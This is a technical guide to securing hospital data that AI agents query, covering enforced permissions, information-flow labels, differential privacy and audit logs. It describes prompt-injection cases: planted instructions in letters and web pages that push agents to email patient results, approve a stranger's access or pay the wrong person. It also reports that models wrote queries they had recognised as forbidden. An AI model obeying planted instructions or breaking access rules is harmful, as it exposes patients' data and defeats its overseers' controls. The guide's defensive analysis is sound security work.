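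The AEPD also calls for regular audits of whether human supervision works. The health service can start by recording refusals, which the FBI does not do, and the time each decision takes. An approver who decides 60 requests in 20 minutes has spent an average of 20 seconds on each. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the rules may already have removed the bad requests. The health service can test whether approvers catch bad requests by adding a few fake ones that should be refused, such as a request for a patient whom no query has flagged.

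If approvers let the fake requests through, the health service should check, before blaming them, whether they had the time and information to notice what was wrong, and whether anyone had complained when they refused a request. The AEPD warns against making supervisors carry the responsibility for a badly designed system.

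## Enforcing permissions while the agent works

The panel's authorisation does not block any queries until someone turns it into permissions, which software outside the model must enforce. This software can be the database itself or a gateway, a program such as the connector that all the agent's requests must pass through. An instruction in the prompt cannot replace these permissions. If the agent's account can open psychiatric notes, a model told to leave them alone can still open them if it misreads the prompt or follows a planted instruction.

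### When the rules are only in the prompt

Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested how well models follow access rules given to them only as text. They defined plausible job roles for 53 databases, such as a sales analyst who may see sales but not staff records. Each model received a question, a role and the role's rules, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest set of databases and 17.8% on the hardest. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 4.9% and 13.3%. Some models identified that a rule applied and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

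These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a rate of 0.1% would mean 40 forbidden queries a day at the health service. Fei and colleagues want the database to enforce the rules, but note that a blocked query leaves the user's question unanswered. It therefore makes sense to give the model the rules too, so that it writes fewer forbidden queries, and to have the database block the rest.

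Developers often give agents security rules without adding software controls to enforce them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research that found no matching software control for 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files that agents load.

### An identity and a credential for each agent

The gateway must first identify which agent sent a query. It is easiest to let the agent log in as the person it works for, or to give it a permanent key with broad access, but *AI Identity* (2026) argues that both destroy accountability. If an agent uses a consultant's login to open 500 files at three in the morning, the query log records that the consultant opened them.

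It is better to give each agent its own identity and to name both the user and the agent in every request. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the agent starts with a token, a signed piece of data that proves who the user is. It exchanges this for a new token that names the user and the agent separately. If the agent passes work to another agent, the next token adds that agent's name, so the gateway can trace the whole chain.

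Credentials should also expire quickly. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the real credential and can give the agent a token for a single call. If the health service's vault issues tokens only while the authorisation is in force, the agents will lose access on 1 July 2027 without anyone having to switch them off. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that cancelling a token blocks future reads and cannot recall information the agent has already sent.

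Many tokens are also too broad. Many web services use the OAuth standard to let a program act for a user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of an OAuth token that lets an agent make bank transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Similarly, a hospital's token might let an agent read letters without specifying whose. The database therefore needs its own rules about which data a query can return.

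### Rules for columns and rows

Column-level rules limit what kinds of information a query can return, and row-level rules limit whose. The specimen authorisation lists six laboratory fields. A database administrator can give the agent's account access to only those columns, and any query for a home address will then fail.

The agent's account should be read-only by default. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends this to limit the damage if an agent fails or is misused. Read-only access protects the accuracy of the records but not the patients' privacy, since an agent can leak a diagnosis without changing any records.

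The specimen's rule on letters shows how row-level rules work. The agent may read a letter only if a laboratory query has flagged the patient within the past 24 hours and the letter is dated after the abnormal result. To enforce this, the connector records each flag in a table, with the patient number, the date of the result and the time of the flag. The database adds the same conditions to every query for letters. If the agent asks for all letters that mention potassium, it gets only those that meet the conditions. The agent must not be able to write to this table, because it could then flag any patient.

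Filtering out records without telling the agent can mislead it. If a letter is hidden, the agent may conclude that nobody wrote one, so its output should state which records it was able to search.

### Delegation as an intersection

An agent that acts for an operator should have access only to data that the operator may see and that the task allows.

Suppose a nurse in the kidney clinic starts a task. The nurse is allowed to see the results, appointments, letters and prescriptions of the clinic's 6,000 patients. That day's searches have flagged 300 patients across the health service, and the task covers their results, appointments and letters. Twelve of the 300 attend the kidney clinic.

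- *O* = {results, appointments, letters, prescriptions} × {6,000 kidney patients}
- *T* = {results, appointments, letters} × {300 flagged patients}
- *O* ∩ *T* = {results, appointments, letters} × {12 flagged kidney patients}

The nurse cannot use the agent to read a heart patient's letters, and the agent cannot use the nurse's access to read prescriptions.

If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's rights must lie within the same set. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) enforces this at each handover and lets each right expire separately. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), standard tokens can record who passed work to whom, but they do not automatically reduce the rights at each step. A token that allows an agent to read documents and send email also cannot forbid the agent from emailing what it has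 read.

Many of the health service's searches would run on a schedule, with no nurse logged in. For these, the health service would have to treat the follow-up team as the operator and define the team's rights explicitly. In a hospital where staff can already open almost any record, intersecting the operator's rights with the task's limits restricts the agent little more than the task's limits alone.

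### Attributes and caps

Role-based access control, which Fei and colleagues tested, depends on the requester's job, but the rule on letters also depends on the patient, the date and an earlier query. This is called attribute-based access control, in which software decides each request using facts about the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances. For example, it could let an agent open a file only if the authorisation is current, the patient is an adult and the patient's address is not protected. If any of those facts are wrong, perhaps because the register of protected addresses is a week out of date, the software can apply the rule correctly and still let the agent open the wrong file.

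Permitted queries can also add up to too much access, so the gateway needs caps on rate and volume. Even if each search can return at most 500 patients, 39,600 pattern searches a day could retrieve 19.8 million rows, nearly ten times the number of patients in the store. It is better to limit how many different patients' details reach the model each day. With a limit of 5,000 a day, someone who stole the agents' credentials would need 400 days to go through the whole store.

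All the agents must share this cap. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase and an agent that delegates it to two others, each allowed to buy one item. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two items. To prevent this, the gateway must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step. The health service also needs a named person who can raise the cap, for instance when a laboratory reissues thousands of corrected results.

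### The confused deputy

A program with broad rights is risky when it acts for people with narrow ones. In a classic example from the computer scientist Norm Hardy, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its output, so a user could make it overwrite the billing file by entering that file's name. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it used authority from one party on a file named by another, without checking whether the authority was meant for that user's request.

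Hossen (2026) shows in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that agents browsing the web with a user's login have the same weakness. A note planted on a web page led them to approve a stranger's request for access to the user's account. Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval did not reliably prevent this. Hossen then had the service check each approval the agent submitted against what the task had named before the agent started. The agents kept submitting the bad approvals, but the service refused them all and still completed those users had asked for.

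In the health service, a nurse could use an agent with access to all 2 million records to look up a patient of another clinic. The intersection rule prevents this by limiting the agent to data that both the nurse's permissions and the task allow it to read. A planted instruction could still make the agent misuse that data, so the gateway also has to track where information came from and where it may go.

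### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses two kinds of label. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and a trust label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules:

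- **Trust:** an action with consequences may go ahead only if the data behind it are trusted.
- **Secrecy:** information may go to a recipient only if everyone who would receive it may read it.

The secrecy rule limits where an agent can send data, although a planted instruction can still redirect the agent. The trust rule stops the agent from taking important actions once untrusted text could have influenced it.

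### One query, step by step

Suppose the health service gives its agent a tool for sending messages, which the specimen authorisation forbids. The agent checks one patient's potassium result and then opens a letter from an outside clinic, in which someone has hidden an instruction to email the patient's results to an outside address.

| Step | Who may read what is in the context | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
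| The agent receives its task | Anyone | Yes |
| A query returns the potassium result | Follow-up nurses, kidney clinic and ward staff | Yes |
| The outside letter enters the context | Follow-up nurses and kidney clinic | No |
| The agent tries to email the outside address | The gateway refuses | – |

The email breaks both rules because the context is untrusted and the recipient isn't allowed to read the data. The gateway checks only the labels, so it blocks the email no matter how strongly the letter has influenced the model. But the trust rule would also block a useful message to the kidney clinic, even though its staff are allowed to read everything in the context.

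FIDES avoids some of these refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores the letter in a variable, and a second model with no tools reads it. The main model can query the second model about whether anyone has arranged a repeat test and receive only "yes" or "no". Costa and colleagues argue that such a short answer is unlikely to carry a planted instruction, so the policy can let the agent continue.

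A planted line might still make the second model wrongly answer "yes", which would remove the patient from the nurses' list. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about a yes-or-no answer that determines whether confidential data leave an organisation. Nurses should therefore check a sample of the patients the agent leaves out because of a letter.

### How well the labels worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat systems. Some of the data in these systems contain planted instructions. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. The checks stopped every attack on both agents, so the main benefit of hiding the text was to keep the agent useful. With the checks on, FIDES completed 41–59% of tasks, depending on the system, compared with 20–73%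 for the ordinary agent. FIDES's average was 8% higher.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark targeted. A hospital has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. If it trusts letters from a partner hospital, the trust rule will not stop an attack planted in one of them. FIDES also allows some leaks through the agent's choice of actions, a weakness that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) considers serious. If an agent contacts an HIV clinic about a patient, anyone who sees the recipient learns something, even if the message is empty.

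*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) plans more of the work in advance. The model writes a complete plan before it sees any data, and software checks the labels throughout the plan before running it. Results that the agent saves for later tasks keep their labels. Planning ahead provided most of the protection in a test of 949 attacks on AgentDojo tasks. Four attacks succeeded against planning alone, and adding the label checks stopped those too. But when there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because the plans used outside data in important actions.

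Other successors try to reduce that drawback or cover different attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which takes the security policies into account when it plans. It completes more tasks, with less human oversight, than earlier systems that only enforced the same policies. FIDES assumes the user is honest, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) covers users who try to trick the agent. Code outside the model tracks which records the agent has seen and checks outgoing messages against all of them, so it can catch paraphrases as well as copies.

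Large searches also risk what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", where data pick up so many labels that the labels no longer distinguish anything. If an agent reads 300 patients' records together, there may be nobody allowed to read all of them, and the gateway will then block every output. The health service can avoid this by starting a fresh context for each patient. The paper also recommends using labels in addition to narrow access, not as a substitute for it.

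### Fixed rules and rules that a model helps to apply

A fixed rule can check a date or a recipient, but not easily whether a free-text search fits the purpose of a task. AgentGuard, by Luo and colleagues, combines fixed rules with a model's assessment and human review. The rules can depend on earlier calls in the same session, so a hospital could block outgoing messages after an agent has read a letter. Adding the system to an agent takes about ten lines of code. Luo and colleagues report no experiment, so there are no figures on how many attacks AgentGuard stops or how much useful work it blocks.

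*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's role more tightly. For each tool call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the details of the call match the request. The system then applies a fixed list of rules to the answers to reach a decision, and refuses anything that no rule covers. In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but the agent reads a planted note with instructions to pay Eve instead. The payment tool fits Alice's goal, but the recipient does not match her request, so the system blocks the payment.

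| System and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 70–99% → 41–59% | A second model reads hidden text |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% | Software checks the whole plan |
| MetaPermit, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% | A model assesses each tool call |
| MetaPermit, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.1% | 62.8% → 53.9% | A model assesses each tool call |

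The starting figures are for an unprotected agent, except SPA's, which are for the same planning method without label checks. The task figures for MetaPermit come from runs under attack and the others from runs without attacks, so the rows are not a ranking. Each model was tested with MetaPermit against 7,545 attacks. The 0.1% represents six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and the agent took no malicious action.

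Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests to MetaPermit 20 times each, and only 42% of the requests got the same decision every time. This was better than the 32% for a model that decided directly, but a fixed rule applied to the same facts would always give the same decision. Inconsistency matters in a hospital because staff cannot easily explain to a patient why the software refused a search on Monday and allowed it on Tuesday.

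Fixed rules are also faster and cheaper to run. In Shah and Kathrotia's 240 test tasks, fixed checks took microseconds. MetaPermit needs a model to assess each new tool call, which could mean up to 40,000 extra model calls a day at the health service. Ma and colleagues give no figures for its delay or price. They report that CaMeL, an earlier system that also separates planning from untrusted text, uses 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge for.

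The health service should therefore use fixed rules for anything the database can check, such as fields, dates, flags and recipients. A model can assess whether a free-text search fits the task. But like the second model that helps with approvals, it should never grant access that the fixed rules deny.

### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo's standard attacks are becoming too easy for models to resist. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), all the models tested resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement, yet OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A low success rate on old attacks is weak evidence of how a defence would cope with an attacker who adapts to it, so adaptive attacks require separate testing.

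The tasks are also short and the data stores small. Ma and colleagues allowed at most 15 rounds of tool use per task. MetaPermit did much worse on their second benchmark, which has longer, more open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, it completed 9–19% of these tasks in the three settings, compared with 45–69% for the unprotected agent. Many hospital tasks may resemble these longer tasks more than the simple ones.

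In long tasks, agents summarise earlier work to save space, and the summaries can leave out rules the agent must follow. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summarising tools kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. Labels can disappear in the same way, so the gateway should store them outside the context, where the model cannot rewrite them.

Access to individual people's records also gets little attention. The main benchmark from Fei and colleagues has rules for columns but not rows. It also leaves out inference, such as working out a forbidden salary from a permitted hourly wage and number of hours. Preventing inference calls for limits on answers as well as on access. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should examine which unauthorised actions remain possible, not just what the agent did. An agent that could open 2 million files but opened only the right ten would pass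 an ordinary test, although its permissions would be far too broad.

### Narrow access and the purpose-built extract

Narrow permissions make some legitimate tasks fail. For example, the only evidence of a patient's repeat test at a private clinic may be in a letter that the agent cannot open. Explaining a refusal clearly can help. Ma and colleagues reran 70 cases in which MetaPermit had blocked a call. Among the runs with a refusal, agents completed 50% of the tasks when they received a specific explanation and 32.5% when they received only a general refusal. Explanations to the agent should not include details of the withheld records.

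Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing different ways of doing a task before setting permissions. For example, an agent could summarise approved records on the organisation's own computers, or send a larger set to an outside service. The second plan might need all of its permissions, even though the first does the job with less exposure. They also suggest authorising a small amount of exploration so that the agent can find a suitable plan before it gets wider access.

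The least intrusive plan is often to give the agent an extract built for its task instead of the whole store. Each hour, a fixed program could copy the results that meet the authorisation's conditions, along with the permitted fields and later letters. If 10,000 patients meet the conditions, the extract covers 0.5% of the health service's patients. The agent cannot reach the other 99.5%, even if it makes a mistake, follows a planted instruction or is controlled by someone who has stolen its credentials. Reviewers can also read the program's query in advance.

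An extract creates a second copy of sensitive data that the health service must secure and delete. It also goes out of date, so a dangerous potassium result might need to go straight to a doctor instead of waiting for the next hourly copy. The most serious risk is an error in the selection. If the program does not recognise one laboratory's code for potassium, the agent will never see the patients whose results use that code, and nobody will be able to tell from its output that they are missing. The health service should regularly compare the extract with a random sample from the full store. A nurse can check the full record for the few patients whose follow-up the agent cannot determine from the extract.

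## Limiting what answers reveal and where results go

An agent can obey every permission and still reveal a secret, because someone can combine two permitted answers to work it out. Answers can also remain in caches, notes and messages after the task ends, where the database's rules no longer apply.

### Two counts that reveal one patient

Suppose the health service lets managers ask an agent for patient counts but not names. A manager knows a neighbour was born on 14 March 1961 and wants to find out whether the neighbour has HIV. The agent reports that 84 patients in the neighbour's district have HIV. The manager then asks for the same count without anyone born on 14 March 1961, and the answer is 83.

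84 − 83 = 1

One patient with that birth date has HIV. If the neighbour is the only patient in the district with that birth date, the manager now knows the neighbour's diagnosis. In a district of 12,000 patients, about two-thirds would be the only patient with their exact birth date, assuming birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years.

Dwork and Roth (2014) call this a differencing attack in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Both counts cover dozens of people, so a rule against small groups would allow them. Encryption would not help either, as Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, because the database is working as it should. The connector could block queries that mention a birth date, but there are other ways to remove one person from a count. For example, the manager could run the same query on Monday and Tuesday if the neighbour was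 the only patient to join or leave the district's list in between.

### Too many answers that are too accurate

Adding a small error to each count would hide a difference of one. But in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors fail if someone can ask enough questions. They considered a database of *n* people, each with a secret that is either yes or no, such as an HIV diagnosis. The attacker knows enough about these people to tell them apart, and can ask how many members of any chosen group have the secret. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the two main results:

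- **With unlimited questions:** if every count is wrong by at most *E* people, the attacker can work out the secrets of all but 4*E* people. Errors of up to 5% of *n* would still expose 80% of the secrets.
- **With a realistic number of questions:** if the errors are well below √*n*, an ordinary computer can recover almost all the secrets from random questions. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to *n*.

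In the proof of the unlimited version, the attacker asks about every possible group and discards any guess at the full list of secrets whose count for some group differs from the answer by more than *E*. If a guess is wrong about more than 4*E* people, it must have a wrong "no" for more than 2*E* of them or a wrong "yes" for more than 2*E*. The attacker has asked about exactly that group, and the guess's count for it is more than 2*E* away from the true count. The true count is within *E* of the answer, so the guess's count is more than *E* away from the answer, and the attacker discards the guess.

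For a district of 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100. Counts accurate to within a few patients would therefore be dangerous if someone could ask around 10,000 suitable questions. The health service's agents send that many queries in six hours. Their normal queries would not cover the necessary mix of groups, but a dishonest operator could write a program whose queries did. Such attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers used them against Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical queries safely. A reconstruction by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt stronger protection for the 2020 census.

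Errors larger than √*n* do not guarantee safety. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that answers every question from a random half of its records. Nobody can reconstruct the half it ignores, but the answers can reveal everything about the people in the other half.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Software could instead use query auditing, which compares each new query with the earlier ones and refuses any that would complete an attack. This is difficult in general, and Dwork and Roth note that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure that can always tell whether two queries form a differencing attack. Refusing a query can also reveal the information the refusal was meant to protect.

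Suppose three patients have had 15 psychiatric appointments between them, and someone asks for the highest number that any one of them has had. If the answer is 5, all three must have had 5, so the software refuses to give it. The software would have given any higher answer, because that would leave it unclear how many appointments each patient had. Anyone who knows how the software works can therefore tell from the refusal that each patient had 5.

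Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim avoided this problem with simulatable auditing. The software decides whether to answer without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the person asking already knows. If any answer consistent with that history would reveal a secret, it refuses. In the example, it would always refuse to give the highest number, because 5 is a possible answer. The person asking could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* describe this guarantee as provable. However, the software also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

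Agents can similarly leak information through what they leave unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes an attacker who shares a page of true and invented facts about someone and asks the agent to delete the entries that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the entries that remain are the true ones. The attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the only defence was detailed rules in the agent's prompt. FlowSeal, the paper's system of checks outside the model, reduced this to 2.3%.

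FlowSeal's checker returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation might describe the protected record. The health service should be equally careful with error messages. If the agent tells an outsider "no such record" for one patient and "access denied" for another, it has confirmed that the second record exists.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what answers can reveal by adding random noise, and it measures the limit. Let *M* be a method of answering queries that involves some randomness. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's records. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set *S* of possible answers,

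Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.01, a result can become at most about 1% more likely. If ε is 1, it can become up to about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including the neighbour's birth date.

The standard method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It depends on the query's sensitivity, Δ*f*, which is the most that one person's records can change the true answer. For a count of patients, Δ*f* is 1. The mechanism adds a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

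(1/2*b*) e^(−|*x*|/*b*), where *b* = Δ*f*/ε

The average size of the error is *b*, so if ε is 0.1, a count is wrong by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in 20. The manager in the example might get 91 and 79 instead of 84 and 83, and the difference would reveal almost nothing about the neighbour. The protection works because the true counts are only 1 apart. Any number the mechanism reports is at most 1 closer to one true count than to the other, so its probabilities under the two counts differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

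An organisation has to be clear about whose data the guarantee covers. If a laboratory table has one row for each test, a system that protects single rows protects individual tests, not the patient's whole record. For a patient with 30 tests, a guarantee of 0.1 for each row weakens to 3. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on assessing suppliers' claims about such systems.

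### How the privacy budget runs out

Each answer reveals a little, and the ε values add up. This rule is called basic composition. If the health service answered all 40,000 of a day's queries with ε set at 0.01, the total would be

40,000 × 0.01 = 400

At this setting, a single count is wrong by 100 on average. But if an operator asked the same question 40,000 times and got fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would usually be within about one patient of the truth. The privacy guarantee would then allow one person's records to make a result e^400 times as likely, a number with 174 digits, so it would rule out almost nothing. Storing the first noisy answer and repeating it only partly solves this, because an operator can ask the same question in different words, such as "over 64" and "65 or older".

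Dwork and Roth also give a more precise rule, advanced composition. For *k* queries, and allowing a small probability δ that the stated limit fails, the total is

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in a billion, the day's total falls from 400 to about 17. But e^17 is still about 24 million, and a second day would raise the total to about 26. Reducing ε further would make the counts too inaccurate to use.

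Differential privacy therefore suits a small number of planned statistics. The health service could publish the monthly number of forgotten results for each ward with ε at 0.1. If it counts each patient in only one ward, removing one patient changes only one count, so the whole table uses 0.1 of ε from the privacy budget. A year of tables would use 1.2. An average error of 10 would hardly matter for a hospital total of 600 forgotten results a month, but it would make a ward's count of eight useless. All agents and operators must draw on the same budget, and someone has to decide in advance what happens when it runs out.

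Differential privacy does not suit the health service's main task, finding individual patients, because a useful list has to depend on each patient's record and differential privacy is designed to limit that dependence. Suppose a list would include a patient with 99% probability because her record shows a forgotten result. With ε at 0.1, the list would have to include her with at least 90% probability even if her record were not in the database.

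### Limits for searches that must find people

For these searches, the health service should give operators who need only statistics a fixed set of reports, with no option to define their own groups. Before the agent runs any reports, staff can then check every pair for differences that would expose somebody. A minimum group size also helps against casual curiosity, although it does not stop differencing. Reports should show "fewer than five" for any count from zero to four. If they show zero and hide only one to four, a hidden count reveals that somebody in the group has the diagnosis.

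A fixed output format limits how much a list can reveal. The specimen authorisation lets the agent give a reason for flagging each patient, and a free-text reason could include anything the agent has read in a letter. The agent should instead choose from a short set of codes, such as "no repeat test found".

The narrowest useful answer is a yes or no, like the one FIDES gives its main model about a repeat test. But 21 such answers are enough to pick out any one of 2 million patients, because each can halve the number remaining and 2^21 is about 2.1 million. An operator could start by asking whether the only patient with a rare disease has a patient number above 1 million. The service should therefore fix the question as well as the form of the answer, and limit the number of questions allowed per task.

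### Results that stay in memory and caches

The laboratory database's permissions do not automatically apply to copies of its results. When the agent finds a patient with high potassium, the result enters the agent's context and may also go into a cache, a temporary store that saves repeating a query. The agent might save a note to its long-term memory, and other software might add the note to a search index. The patient's number goes on the nurses' list, which somebody may download. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives the result too.

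*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that operating-system designs for agent memory offer useful mechanisms, such as storage tiers and checkpoints, but don't specify a governance policy.

A saved result can be sensitive even if it contains no sensitive field. For example, a psychiatric team's agent might use lithium prescriptions to find patients who need a kidney test, because lithium can damage the kidneys, and save the list as "patients due a kidney test". If a follow-up agent that is not allowed to see psychiatric prescriptions later requests a list with that name, it receives the saved copy, which contains only patients who take lithium.

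Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, propose attaching a lineage to each saved result, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. For a result *a* and a department *d*, let *S*(*a*) be the sensitive columns used to produce the result and *P*(*d*) the columns that the department may read. The memory releases the result only if

*S*(*a*) ⊆ *P*(*d*)

The lithium list fails this test because *S*(*a*) includes a column that the follow-up agent is not allowed to read. The agent must then run a new query on data it is allowed to use.

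Sangaraju and Vissa compared this rule with ordinary shared memory in simulations of three company departments. Ordinary memory leaked restricted information in 18.8% of cases with one set of tables and 25.5% with another. The lineage rule leaked nothing, which follows from its design if the lineage is complete, so its effect on performance is more informative. The share of requests that memory could answer fell from 95.8% to about 82%, adding roughly 13 database queries per 100 requests. The check took less than 14 millionths of a second.

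Incomplete lineage quickly weakens the protection. When the lineage record included only half the columns, leakage was 16.3% with the first set of tables, almost as high as with no rule. Leakage fell to zero only when the record was 75–90% complete. Sangaraju and Vissa therefore have software extract the lineage from each query instead of asking the agent to report it. In a small trial with a real agent and nine exchanges, nothing leaked.

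If the extraction fails, their system treats the result as if it contained every sensitive column. They argue that gaps in the lineage will therefore mostly cause unnecessary refusals, but this is too optimistic for one of the gaps they describe. A query may read from a database view, a saved query that looks like a table. If the software records only the view's name, the extraction appears to have succeeded and nothing triggers a refusal. A "frailty score" calculated from psychiatric notes years ago could be released in the same way. The health service would need to trace its views and scores back to their sources before relying on the rule. Even then, the rule checks one result at a time, so it would not stop the manager's differencing attack.

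Lineage also helps track whether information can be trusted. *MemLineage* (2026) tests a form of laundering in which a model rewrites untrusted text and saves it as its own note. If an agent summarises a letter containing a planted instruction, it may treat the summary as its own reliable work in a later task. The summary should therefore keep the letter's "untrusted" label.

A simpler solution is to save no patient data. The specimen authorisation already bans saving notes to memory, and an agent that looks for forgotten results can check the database again the next day. Saving nothing also avoids the need to control access to patient data in memory. According to Sangaraju and Vissa, *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of shared memory in settings that include medicine, found no method that controlled access robustly without making the agent less useful.

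### Messages to agents, staff and outside companies

Sangaraju and Vissa cite AgentLeak, a benchmark in which messages between agents leaked sensitive data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. Auditing only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations. The gateway should therefore apply the same rules to messages between agents as to emails.

FlowSeal does this for every attempt to write or share something, including summaries, which inherit the restrictions of their sources, as in FIDES. In one test, the attacker asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so that disclosing the data looked like ordinary teamwork. Leakage fell from 52.2% with the prompt-based defence to 0.5% with FlowSeal. Agents with FlowSeal succeeded 72.4% of the time on harmless tasks, close to the best rival's 75.9%.

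FlowSeal did much worse when the agent was supposed to share sensitive data. Even though the person concerned would have agreed if asked, only 32.7% of the authorised information reached the recipient, compared with 61–86% for the other defences. This seems to be mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. In a hospital, this could mean that two-thirds of the warnings to a kidney clinic never arrived. The health service should approve routine recipients in advance, with the exact fields each may receive, so that warnings do not depend on the agent asking for consent.

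The hospital needs stricter terms with a company that supplies the model because it cannot inspect every copy of the data the company holds. The contract should cover prompts, outputs, temporary caches and any records the company keeps to investigate misuse. A company that promises not to train on the data may still keep it.

### Rules for keeping, sharing and deleting results

The European Court of Human Rights required rules for transferring and destroying intercepted material. The health service needs the same kinds of rules for every place that search results can reach. The periods below are suggestions for the health service's agents.

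| Where the data are | How long they stay | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Context and working notes | Until the task ends | A separate context for each patient |
| Cache and hourly extract | One hour | A new permission check at each use |
| Long-term memory | No patient data | Descriptions of tables only |
| Search index | Until the source is deleted or restricted, plus 24 hours at most | The same access rules as the source |
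| Nurses' list | 30 days after follow-up is settled | No downloads to personal devices |
| Another agent | Until its part of the task ends | Only the fields it needs |
| Outside model company | Until it returns the answer | No training and no other use |

Clinical decisions should be stored in the patient's medical record, which the hospital keeps under its usual rules. Transcripts that reviewers need should be stored with the query log, where the agent cannot read them.

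Anyone who receives a result should also receive its deletion date and a list of permitted uses. For example, a kidney clinic might be allowed to use a potassium result to treat the patient, but not to add it to a research database without separate approval. The hospital that supplies the result should record who received it, so that it can tell them if the result turns out to be wrong. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must normally inform the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

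Derived data need the same treatment as the records they came from. If an agent summarizes a laboratory result due for deletion on 30 June and a letter due for deletion on 1 March, it should delete the summary on 1 March or rewrite it without the letter. The same applies to risk scores and to the lists of numbers that a search index uses to represent a letter's meaning. A lineage makes this practical by letting the service find everything that an agent produced from a particular letter. Published totals that reveal nothing about any one patient can stay. A model trained on the letter is much harder to correct, which is another reason to prohibit training.

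Changes to the rules should also apply to saved results. If the health service adds gambling clinic appointments to its list of sensitive data, results saved earlier may still have the old labels. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend recalculating a result's labels when someone next requests it. Deleting the whole cache is simpler if it holds only an hour's work.

Backups are a common way for deleted data to return. The service should keep a list of deleted record numbers, without the records' contents, and use it to delete those records again whenever staff restore a backup. Staff can test the whole deletion process by adding a record for an invented patient with an unusual name, letting the agents process it, and then deleting it. They then search every cache, index, report and agent memory for the name. They should also search for facts from the record, because a summary may have left out the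 name.

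## Keeping a query log that can be trusted

Staff can discover a wrong permission or a missing label only from a record of what the agents did. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A long log can also be nearly useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back.

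### What each entry should contain

Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. The health service's agents may open a patient's letters only within 24 hours of a laboratory query flagging that patient. If the log records every search but omits the time of the flag, nobody can tell whether any search for letters obeyed the rule.

The table shows one complete entry, for an invented patient, and why a reviewer needs each field.

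| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 458,209; 12 January 2027, 10:55:31 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
| Operator | Follow-up team, scheduled run | Someone must answer for the search |
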